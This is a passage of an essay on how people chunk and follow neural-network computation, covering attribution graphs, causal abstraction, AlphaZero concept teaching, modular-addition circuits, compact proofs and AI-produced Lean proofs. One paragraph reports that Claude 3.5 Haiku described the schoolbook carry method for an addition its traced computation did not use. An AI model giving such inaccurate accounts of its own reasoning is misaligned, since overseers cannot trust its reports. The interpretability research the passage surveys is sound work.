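The three-way interaction is 3 + 1 = 4. The same formula gives 1 for each single bit and −2 for each pair, so all the interactions add up to 3 − 6 + 4 = 1, which is the output.

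A rule can have a large high-order interaction and still give a person little to carry from step to step. Someone who reads eight bits in order can work out their parity by remembering just one bit, although the eight-way interaction has a size of 128. The rule "all three bits are 1" also requires remembering one bit, and its three-way interaction is only 1. Conversely, a rule with only low-order interactions can give a person a lot to carry. When two address bits pick one of four data bits, the rule is a sum of four terms with three bits each, so no interaction involves more than three inputs. But packing the four data bits takes 16 labels, one for each combination.

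The measure also describes only one input at a time. With the bits 1, 1 and 0, replacing the last bit with the baseline changes nothing, so the three-way interaction is zero even though the rule is still parity.

*Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) reports that in trained networks, interactions among a few inputs carry over from training examples to new ones better than interactions among many. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) supports this by comparing the interactions that appear in training and test samples.

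Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, but they also define order differently, as the number of other inputs present when they measure how two inputs interact. Networks for images, text and three-dimensional shapes all had strong interactions when very few or nearly all of the other inputs were present, and weaker ones in between. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible contexts. With 20 other inputs, there is one way to include none and one way to include all, but 184,756 ways to include ten, so the training signal varies much more in that case.

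A strong high-order interaction in a neural network is not necessarily a high-arity concept. If two inputs affect each other in the same way in every context, their interaction is equally strong at every order, although it involves only two inputs. Networks that Deng and colleagues trained to rely on low-order interactions generalised better and were harder to fool, while those that relied on high-order interactions fitted their training data better.

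All these counts depend on what the researchers treat as one input. For images, one input is often a patch of many pixels. An interaction between two patches counts as low-order only because the researchers have already grouped the pixels.

### Supernodes

Researchers also chunk variables when they describe what happens inside a network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. They built a replacement model that approximately reproduces the original using 30 million features, few of which are active at any moment. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, in which the nodes are active features and the arrows show how features affect one another. They removed the nodes and arrows that contributed little, then manually grouped features with related meanings and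 similar roles into "supernodes".

One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". In the simplified graph, a supernode labelled "Dallas" promotes one labelled "Texas". A "capital" supernode promotes "say a capital", which together with "Texas" promotes "say Austin".

A supernode meets Halford's description of a conceptual chunk quite well. The reader treats "Texas" as a single thing and relates it to "Dallas" and "say Austin", without representing any relation among the features inside it. But the chunk exists only in the researchers' description, since the features continue to act separately in the network. The five kinds of loss described earlier all apply to the simplified graph:

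| What the reader can no longer see | Example in the Dallas graph |
|---|---|
| Relations among the packed features | Whether the "Texas" features promote one another |
| How one packed feature relates to something outside | Whether a particular "Texas" feature promotes "say Austin", has no effect on it or works against it |
| How the packed features and something outside work jointly | Whether "say Austin" needs several "Texas" features at once, or any one is enough |
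| Which members of the group are active | Whether another prompt about Texas activates the same features |
| Links between groups | Whether the "Texas" features that "Dallas" activates are the same ones that promote "say Austin" |

The last loss could make a reader see a path that does not exist. If "Dallas" activates one "Texas" feature and a different "Texas" feature promotes "say Austin", the simplified graph still shows an unbroken chain from "Dallas" to "say Austin", much as a join can produce a false row.

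Lindsey and colleagues tested their groups by changing the activity in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" and "say Austin" features weakened, but the "say a capital" features hardly changed. A real chain would produce this result, although the model also used a shortcut to the answer that may explain part of the effect. When they then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

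The swap is good evidence that the "Texas" group as a whole represents the state. It is much weaker evidence about the individual features, because the researchers changed them all together. Some swaps with places that were not US states needed stronger activation to change the answer, so the groups were not fully interchangeable.

Anyone with access to the full graph can unpack "Texas" and inspect its features, so most of the losses are temporary for them. Some losses are permanent because the replacement model does not match the original exactly, and the graph represents the difference with error nodes that nobody can interpret. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the simplified versions as subjective.

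*ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping. The paper reports often finding features that respond to similar inputs but push the output in opposite directions. Its program therefore compares both what activates a feature and what the feature does, and avoids grouping features with opposing effects. This guards against one of the most misleading losses in the table, but only for the examples the program has compared.

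*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a method that groups features with the same role and name, such as those that respond most strongly to "Texas". The researchers then swap two groups by suppressing one and strengthening the other, and compare the effect with that of changing the most influential features regardless of their names. Without this comparison, a successful swap might only show that the group contained influential features.

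The names limit what a supernode can express. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a language model groups features into supernodes and must name each one in fewer than five everyday words, covering at most two concepts. It leaves features ungrouped if they are only weakly related to the prompt or the output. These rules produce readable graphs, but they work best for concepts that people already have. A feature that depends on ten things at once would probably get a name that covers one or two of them, or none at all.

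### Testing a chunk by swapping its value

Replacing Texas with California is an informal version of causal abstraction. In this method, a researcher proposes a simple algorithm for what the network does, then tests whether some part of the network plays the role of one of the algorithm's variables. *Parasite Features* (2026) explains that to run this test, the researcher runs the network on one input, replaces the value of the proposed variable with its value for a second input, and lets the network finish.

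Suppose a network sees two pairs of shapes and answers yes if both pairs match or neither does. The researcher proposes that it first works out whether each pair matches, and wants to test the variable for the first pair:

| | First pair | Second pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | circle, circle: match | star, star: match | yes |
| Second input | circle, square: no match | star, cross: no match | yes |
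| First input after the swap | no match | match | no, if the proposal is correct |

The network outputs "yes" for both original inputs, so a "no" after the swap is hard to explain unless the researcher has found the right variable. Researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs and report the interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the predicted output.

The proposed variable is a chunk. "Match" covers two circles, two stars and every other matching pair, though the network's internal activity may differ for each. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) calls the set of low-level values that share one high-level value a fiber. If the chunk is safe, all members of a fiber lead to the same answers, whatever the second pair is. This is the column test again, and missing cases can mislead here too, because nobody can try every pair of inputs.

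Researchers also have to decide where in the network to look. Information about the first pair may be spread over many units that do other things too. Researchers therefore recode the network's activity with a reversible function, called an alignment map, which is meant to gather the variable in one place. They usually use only linear maps, which just scale the units' activities and add them up.

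*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, any network can match any algorithm perfectly, provided that both give the same answers on the inputs tested and two fairly weak assumptions hold. The assumptions are that different inputs always produce different internal activity, and that the later part of the network can produce every possible answer.

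These assumptions make the map powerful enough to carry out the algorithm's computation itself. If every input produces different activity, the activity identifies the input, so the map can assign the value that the algorithm's variable should have. After the swap, the map has to turn the new value back into activity. For every answer, some activity leads the rest of the network to it, so the map can produce activity that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts.

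Sutter and colleagues confirmed in experiments that this can happen. They used untrained language models with random settings and a task that requires working out which of two people receives something. With a flexible map, the interchange-intervention accuracy was 100%. They also found good matches for very small trained models that could not do the task.

The event names that Halford and colleagues considered had a similar flaw, because someone had to process the original relation to assign them. Here the network's activity on each input serves as that input's name, and the alignment map does the processing, so a perfect score may reflect what the map computes rather than what the network computes.

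Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this, but there is growing evidence that networks do not encode all information linearly. A linear map may therefore miss a variable that the network encodes, while a very flexible map may find one that the network does not encode. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between the two. They found that the maps needed for a perfect match became simpler as a model was trained, so the complexity of the map is worth reporting along with its accuracy. The choice is harder for a high-arity concept, because a map that combines many variables in a complicated way could be either recovering the concept from the network or computing it within the map.

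### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A chunk that passes such tests is useful to people only if they can learn it. Chess is a good place to test this, because computers have played better than people for decades and anyone can check whether a move is good. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach some of the world's best players chess concepts from AlphaZero's network, which learned the game through self-play, without using human games.

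The researchers treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal activity. To find one, they compared the moves AlphaZero planned to play with worse sequences it had considered, and looked for a direction in which positions from the better sequence always scored higher. They kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, which ruled out 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because AlphaZero's games represented them no better than human games did.

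Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each studied three or four concepts. They first tried four puzzles per concept, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
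| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because there were so few participants and the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. They also note that the solutions may have encouraged the grandmasters to look for unusual moves in general, although players at this level already do so. Without a group that studied solutions unrelated to the concepts, nobody can tell how much of the improvement was due to the concepts.

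The study does show how such a concept depends on several things together. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to attack a black piece, provokes Black into moving a pawn to h6, and then retreats the bishop to the square a grandmaster would have chosen in the first place. Several moves later, it gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop. This sacrifice leaves White better if the black pawn is on h6, but loses the game if it isn't.

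It is less certain that the grandmasters learned this relation, though they demonstrably gained some ability to find AlphaZero's move in a new position. They did not learn a label, since Schut and colleagues never named the concepts for them. The researchers found it difficult to say what the puzzles for one concept had in common.

On Halford's account, someone who grasps a relation should also be able to reason in other directions, for example by saying which piece would have to stand elsewhere for the plan to fail. A player who had learned only to recognise a type of position might keep recommending the queen sacrifice even with the pawn back on h7. The study did not include questions of this kind, so its results are compatible with either a grasp of the relation or recognition of the type of position.

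Grandmasters also already know thousands of chunks. According to Schut and colleagues, AlphaZero's concepts often combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. A grandmaster may therefore need to relate only three or four variables, such as a weakened king, an active bishop and a sacrifice, to understand a concept that depends on the position of every piece. A beginner would have to relate many more. If so, the experiment shows that experts can connect chunks they already have, but not that people can learn any concept a network has.

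*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) discusses a stricter standard, proposed by the AI researcher Donald Michie. A system meets it if people perform better after being taught what the system has learned than after studying the data alone. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) describes an experiment that included this comparison. Some participants taught themselves a strategy for choosing informative tests on electrical circuits, some received explanations generated by a language model, and others received short explanations by experts. All then attempted two other kinds of problem with a related structure. Their results on these problems are better evidence about relations than results on more circuit problems would be, because the familiar surface details are gone. The researchers concluded that the generated explanations were not yet good enough to teach the strategy.

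### What players learn from engines

Outside the laboratory, professional Go players have studied with strong programs for years. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) examined professional games from 1980 to 2026. Go players surround territory with stones, and the fate of one group of stones often depends on others. The researchers used a Go program to estimate how strongly the groups and disputed areas affect one another, which they called tension. Tension rose over the period, with a peak in 2016 to 2019, just after the program AlphaGo had beaten a top professional.

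Professionals now seem to leave more connected problems unresolved, as the programs do. But the rise began around 2008, well before AlphaGo, and a trend in published games cannot show what caused it. Cerioli and colleagues suggest that people still keep positions slightly simpler than the programs do because human working memory is limited, but they did not test this explanation. Tension also does not measure how many variables a player relates at once, since random moves produce more tension than professional play. Players may have acquired better chunks without being able to relate more of them at once.

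Explanations in words could make the relevant variables explicit, if the explanations are right. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) had language models explain why one chess move is better than another. Each explanation was a rule that is either true or false of a position, such as "Black has a pawn on d6". The rule had to be true of positions that follow the better move and false of those that follow the worse one. The paper then tested each rule on new positions, including some where the better move had been played but a later mistake had lost the advantage.

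The rule about the pawn on d6 failed this last test because the pawn was still there after the mistake. Like a chunk formed from too few cases, the rule separated the positions the model had seen without capturing what mattered. Each rule's score was its lowest accuracy on the three kinds of position. Rules that the language model Fable 5 wrote for individual moves scored 3.1% on average. The average rose to 29.6% when the model first built a set of general rules by checking them against 200,000 positions, and the researchers' program then chose among them.

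The better rules had a drawback of their own, because 19 of Fable 5's 20 general rules combined several ideas. For example, the rule about having a concrete target can be true because of a profitable capture, a weak pawn, an advanced pawn or an attack on the king. A player who hears only that there is a target still has to find out which of these it is.

Fifteen titled players compared explanations of both kinds and preferred those based on general rules in 60% of 232 choices, though the margin of error included an even split. Press and Golubev asked only which explanation was better, so the results don't show whether either kind helped players learn or play better.

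### New words for machine concepts

Existing words may fit a network's concepts badly. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues looked for human concepts, such as control of the centre, in a network that plays chess at grandmaster level. They detected these concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper ones. The deeper layers may use different concepts, or they may encode the human ones in a form the method missed.

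*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new words for the concepts of neural networks, because familiar words can mislead. For example, researchers once named a unit the sentiment neuron because its activity matched the positive or negative tone of a text fairly well, but what it tracks probably differs from what people mean by sentiment. A new word would remind researchers that they still have to find out what it means. It would also be short, and people could combine it with other words.

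To show that this is possible, Hewitt and colleagues added new words to a language model's vocabulary. They adjusted the numbers that represent each new word and left the rest of the model unchanged. One word controlled the length of the model's answers and another made them more varied. A third stood for the kind of answer the model rates highly, and people could use it to find out what such answers are like.

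Hewitt and colleagues also consider the objection that existing words are enough because a long description can replace any new word. They accept that this may be possible, but compare it to describing a house every time one wants to mention it. In Halford's terms, the word is the chunk and the description is its unpacked form. People benefit from having both, and they cannot recover the description from the word alone. Hewitt and colleagues also say that being able to refer to a concept does not mean understanding it. Someone can use the third word to get answers the model rates highly without understanding the concept, like the child reading the speedometer.

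In a later paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers, then asked the model what each word meant. It described the word for incorrect answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". They checked a description by giving it to a model in place of the word and measuring whether it had the same effect.

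This check shows whether a description works for a model, but not whether it works for a person. Some descriptions contained words that seem unrelated to the concept but cause similar behaviour in the model, which Hewitt and colleagues call machine-only synonyms. A person could copy such a word into a prompt and get the intended result without learning anything about what the concept depends on.

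## Following a neural network's computation in steps

People who have no name for a network's concepts can still try to follow how it gets from input to output. The computation is already divided into steps. In each layer, a typical unit multiplies each value from the previous layer by a fixed weight, adds up the products and applies a function of one variable to the total. This function often leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying by a weight and adding to a running total each relate three numbers, and applying the function relates two. Language models also have attention, which determines how much the values at one word contribute at another, but a person can divide that into equally small operations. By Halford's measure, running a network with pencil and paper is about as complex as counting peas.

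It would also take a very long time. One layer of the small network described below has 512 units with 128 inputs each, so it requires 65,536 multiplications. At one per second, a person would need 18 hours for that layer alone, and large language models have billions of weights.

Even someone with enough time to work through every step of a neural network's computation would learn little from it. In long division, the remainder after each step is the amount left to divide, so a person who stops halfway knows what they have worked out so far. But a network passes hundreds or thousands of values from one layer to the next, and few of them represent anything a person would recognize. Someone who stopped halfway would have pages of numbers and no idea which ones mattered or how a different input would change them. To make the computation possible to follow, researchers have to find a few meaningful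 intermediate results and then show that the network uses them.

### Adding on a circle

The best-known success concerns a small network that adds two numbers modulo 113, meaning it gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 50 = 150, and 150 − 113 = 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that the network performs addition as rotation around a circle. Similarly, ten hours after five o'clock is three o'clock because the clock's hand has gone past the top.

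Imagine 113 equally spaced points on a circle. The network represents a number a by the sine and cosine of an angle wa, where w is the angle for one step. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the algorithm:

1. Convert a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and do the same for b.
2. Combine these into the cosine and sine of the total angle:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

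sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. Give every possible answer c a score based on how close it is to the total angle:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer. But if one step is 1/113 of a full turn, the answers on either side score 0.998, so a little noise could change the result. The network therefore does the calculation with several sizes of step and adds up the scores. In the network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely, the main steps were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 1/113 of a turn. This table shows the scores of four possible answers to 100 + 50, assuming that all five steps count equally:

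| Answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 53 does. An answer that looks almost right with one size of step looks wrong with another.

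Nanda and colleagues had three kinds of evidence. The weights that convert numbers into internal activity rise and fall regularly as the number increases, like sines and cosines. The formula for the scores accounts for about 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. The strongest evidence came from removing parts of the network's activity. Its predictions got worse without the part that belongs to any one of the five step sizes, but slightly better without everything that belongs to step sizes other than those five. There would be no reason to expect this if the sines and cosines were only a convenient description.

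The network first memorised the sums it was trained on and failed on new ones. The rotation method developed gradually alongside the memorised answers, but the network began to get new sums right only when training removed those answers. So early in training, a researcher would have found little to follow except a list of answers, even though the network computed them in the same number of layers.

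The algorithm is easier to follow than the raw weights because people can think of it as rotation. Each operation relates only a few numbers in both cases, but with the algorithm a person can think "turn by a, then turn by b, and see where you are". This relates two turns and a position, and the person can unpack it into sines and cosines if necessary. People already had this chunk and the mathematics for detecting it. A network whose method matched no familiar idea would be much harder to work out, even if it were just as small.

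A later study, from 2023, found that networks without attention can add without using these trigonometric identities, according to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024). One alternative is to take the midpoint between the two points on the circle. The line from the centre through the midpoint depends only on a + b, though the midpoint gives a weak signal when the two points are nearly opposite each other. Researchers knew what the middle layer of such a network computed but could not say how its units did it until Yip and colleagues explained it in 2024. The units together approximate the area under a curve, and each one contributes a thin rectangle.

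The original account does apply to some other networks. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) also found periodic activity in a network that added four numbers modulo 31. As the sums grew from two numbers to five, the sudden shift from memorising to getting new sums right became less marked. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that does modular addition on pictures of numbers. However, *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out that this use of sines and cosines is specific to modular addition. Networks that learn other operations, such as doing one rearrangement of a set of objects after another, need a different explanation.

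### Tracing a language model

Nanda and colleagues could study every possible input because there are only 113² = 12,769 pairs of numbers. Nobody can do that for a language model, so Lindsey and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku one prompt at a time, using the attribution graphs described in the previous section.

Researchers found that the model added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other worked out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. The last digit is 5, and if the estimate is a range such as 88 to 97, the only number in it that ends in 5 is 95. Each path relates two inputs to a result, and the final step relates those two results to the answer. A person can easily follow this method and could even use it, although hardly anyone learns to add this way.

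When the model was asked how it got the answer, its response described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. The traced paths do not contain this procedure, so a model's account of its steps is a poor substitute for tracing them.

The model's steps are more like a person's on the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, because most people would use "Texas" as the intermediate result. But the model also takes a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that skips "Texas". Unlike a person working in steps, the model does several things at once, so a clear chain in a graph may be only one of several contributions to the answer.

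Most prompts gave less insight than these, for several reasons:

- The features reproduce the model only approximately, which is why the graphs need error nodes. In a companion paper on the method, researchers tested a smaller model and found that a version built entirely from features predicted the same next word about half the time.
- The full graphs are too big to read. Removing the less important nodes made them about ten times smaller, at the cost of about a fifth of the behaviour they had explained.
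- The method takes the model's attention as given. It can show what information moved from one word to another, but not why the model attended to that word.

The last gap is particularly serious when the main difficulty is choosing where to look, because a graph that begins after that choice leaves out the decisive step. The selection function described earlier is an example, since its address bits determine which data bit matters.

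Another approach is to train networks to be easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on computer code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. For each task, they removed everything the model did not need. What remained was about 16 times smaller than what remained in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

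One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model first detects the quotation mark and whether it is single or double. At the end of the text, attention then finds the opening mark and copies its type, which determines the closing mark. The procedure uses two units in an early layer and a few values passed between layers. This description covers the actual weights, unlike a simplified attribution graph. Gao and colleagues checked that the parts it describes could do the task on their own and that the model failed without them.

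Each unit has few connections, so each step involves few variables, which brings these models closer than ordinary ones to what a person can follow. But the tasks were very simple, and the explanations for harder ones were less complete. The models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models with similar abilities. This gap may shrink, but it could also mean that some of what ordinary networks do is hard to express with few connections.

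### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Compact proofs test an explanation of a network more strictly than a diagram does, because a diagram can look convincing and still leave out things that matter. Gross and colleagues developed the idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), where they tried to prove that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy. The simplest proof is to run the network on every input. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but the proof gets longer with every input. A researcher who understands the network should be able to write a shorter proof by covering many inputs with one argument.

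*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how researchers turn an explanation into a program that takes the network's weights and calculates an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. They judge the explanation by how little computation the program needs and how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the network's actual accuracy.

Gross and colleagues applied this to small networks that pick out the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. The networks work by giving more attention to larger numbers and outputting the one that gets the most. A proof based on this can compare numbers in pairs to establish how much more attention the larger one gets. There are only 2,016 such pairs, although the proof must also show that the smaller numbers cannot distort the output too much.

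The results supported the idea, as proofs that used more understanding of the networks took less computation, and more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. But Gross and colleagues could not do much to shorten the part of the proof about how the chosen number determines the output, and writing the proofs gave them no fundamentally new insights into the networks.

The main obstacle was a problem called compounding structureless errors. An explanation describes the main pattern in the weights, but the actual values differ slightly from that pattern. Suppose these differences leave 100 extra terms, each adding or subtracting 0.01 from a score. If their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel out and typically change the score by about 0.1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, they will almost never change the result. But a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all 100 push in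 the same direction, change the score by 1 and reverse the answer.

The problem gets worse with each step. If the leftover terms could weaken a signal by 20% at each of three steps, the proof can guarantee only that about 51% of it (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) survives, even if the real loss is close to zero. Because the terms have no pattern, no short proof can show that they cancel out. A proof can either check them all, which makes it long, or assume the worst, which makes its guarantee weak. Shannon's argument applies here on a small scale, because something without structure has no description much shorter than a full list.

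Ignoring small terms is therefore reasonable for someone who wants to know what a network usually does, but it has a serious drawback for someone who needs a guarantee. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case proofs with arguments about the typical case. Such arguments would make large networks easier to follow, but they would not rule out rare inputs on which the ignored terms add up to a significant error.

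Wu and colleagues used the method in 2024 on networks that learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible pairs. Using their explanation, they could prove at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, and checking the proof was three times faster than running every pair. They could not get a useful guarantee from the explanations in earlier research alone. Experiments on the networks had seemed to support those explanations well, so trying to prove a guarantee revealed a gap that the experiments had not. The threefold speedup is small, though, and the networks were tiny, with only 14,400 possible inputs.

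### Checked proofs that few people grasp

Mathematical proofs are a useful comparison because they already consist of steps, and AI systems now produce many proofs that people find hard to follow. Researchers often write these proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A Lean proof is fully segmented, so a person can check it without using judgement or holding more than one step in mind at a time.

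The computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes a similar experience from long before Lean in *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. As a new graduate student in 1985, he spent many hours on a manuscript about Johan Håstad's switching lemma, a result about simplifying circuits, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his advisor, Michael Sipser, stopped him and asked for the intuition. Fortnow writes, "I had nothing." He says he really understood the lemma only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a proof based on Kolmogorov complexity, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

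In Halford's terms, carrying out the steps of a proof is easier than representing the structure that makes them the right steps. The second proof helped because it expressed the lemma through an idea that Fortnow could treat as a single unit.

The opposite problem arises when people write proofs in Lean, where they have to spell out everything inside what an expert treats as a single chunk. In *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow discusses a short proof that relies on being able to calculate a certain formula quickly. This is obvious to an expert because the formula uses only a few simple operations, and Fortnow did not mention it when he presented the proof in January 2025. Spelling it out in Lean is very complicated. The de Bruijn factor, which is the ratio of the length of a computer-checked proof to that of the human version, gives a rough idea of how much unpacking is needed. Fortnow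 suspects in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that the factor is very large for theoretical computer science.

People also still have to understand for themselves what a checked proof proves, because the theorem written in Lean may differ from the one they meant to prove. The blog post *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) makes this point and adds that even experts found most of the papers OpenAI had released that month hard to read. One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important claim about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Aaronson wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof had a Lean certificate but that apparently no human had understood it yet. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, told him that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code".

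### From sixty pages to a dial

Later in October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The problem starts with n on/off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names a position for up to three switches, and at least one of those switches must be in its named position. The problem is to find out whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule, and the answer can depend on all the switches together. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts, and the hypothesis was that every method needs a number of steps that grows like 2ᶜⁿ for some fixed c above zero. Both companies found methods that need fewer steps than that, however small c is, once n is large enough, and both have Lean proofs. The website that hosts Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) labels it "Human understanding: some parts".

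In *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, Dias and Lima (2026) use only school algebra to explain the main method in OpenAI's sixty-page proof. Counting the settings that obey all the rules would be easy if the switches fell into separate teams, with no rule involving two teams, because a person could count the good settings for each team and multiply. In hard puzzles, the rules connect the teams. OpenAI's method therefore creates a family of puzzles controlled by a dial, T. At T = 0 the puzzle is the original one, and at certain other positions it nearly splits into teams.

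Their example has three switches and two rules, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3". Five of the eight settings obey both rules, but the rules share switch 2, so the puzzle does not split. Now let the second rule read a blend of switches in place of switch 2:

(1 − T) × switch 2 + T × switch 3

At T = 1 the second rule involves only switch 3, so the two rules can be counted separately. The first has three good settings and the second has one, which gives a total of 3 × 1 = 3. The total at each dial position T is 5 − 2T, a straight line. From the value of 3 at T = 1 and the slope of −2, we can work back to the correct count of 5 at T = 0.

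In harder puzzles, some connections between teams remain at every position of the dial. Each team has a few summaries, such as how many of its switches are on, and the other teams' rules use these instead of the switches. A summary is a chunk by Halford's definition, because it stands in for many variables and hides which switches are on. The method tries every combination of summary values, and for each one it can treat the teams separately. OpenAI's proof thus combines chunking and segmentation, and it has to balance the two because smaller teams are easier to count but need more summaries.

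Within days of the announcement, other researchers posted simpler proofs. Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), mentions two, by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, and says both aimed for simplicity rather than the best bounds. They are simpler partly because they prove weaker bounds. Those bounds still refute the hypothesis, so the simpler proofs are enough for someone who only wants to know why it is false.

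A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they describe as elementary and self-contained. According to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, they say that the main ideas behind its constructions and abstractions are their own, and that ChatGPT was invaluable for exploring definitions and ways to prove things. New concepts therefore seem to have helped. It is harder to tell how much, because Mazor and Pass could also leave out whatever the refutation did not need.

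Dias and Lima kept OpenAI's proof and added a small set of intermediate ideas that a reader can relate to one another. Their dial, teams and summaries correspond to objects that OpenAI's paper already defines in technical language. These ideas also allowed them to answer how far the method could go, which OpenAI's proof does not address. In the example, switch 2 has a weight of 1 − T in the second rule, which starts at 1 and has to reach zero for the connection to disappear. Such a weight can be zero at only a few positions of the dial, so there is always some position where few connections disappear. Dias and Lima use this to prove that the version of the method they describe needs at least about 2 to the power of c√n steps on typical random puzzles, for some fixed c above zero.

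Halford and colleagues treat this kind of flexibility as a sign that someone understands a relation. A person who had only checked each line of the Lean proof would know that the method works but would have no obvious way to find its limits.

Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, did something similar with Anthropic's proof. The algorithm in the proof reduces the counting problem to a single calculation on a network of points. Majdoddin named this calculation the clique sum. The algorithm rewrites the sum as several easier ones, merges groups of points and repeats the process on the smaller network. Using this form, Majdoddin estimated that no algorithm in a broad class of similar ones could beat the best existing methods for 3-SAT on puzzles with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches. Better constants would not help, because the difficulty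 comes from the way the algorithm merges points. Majdoddin chose the questions and decided on every statement, but Claude models searched for and developed the proofs, so a person who makes good use of such a concept may still depend on a machine for many of the steps.
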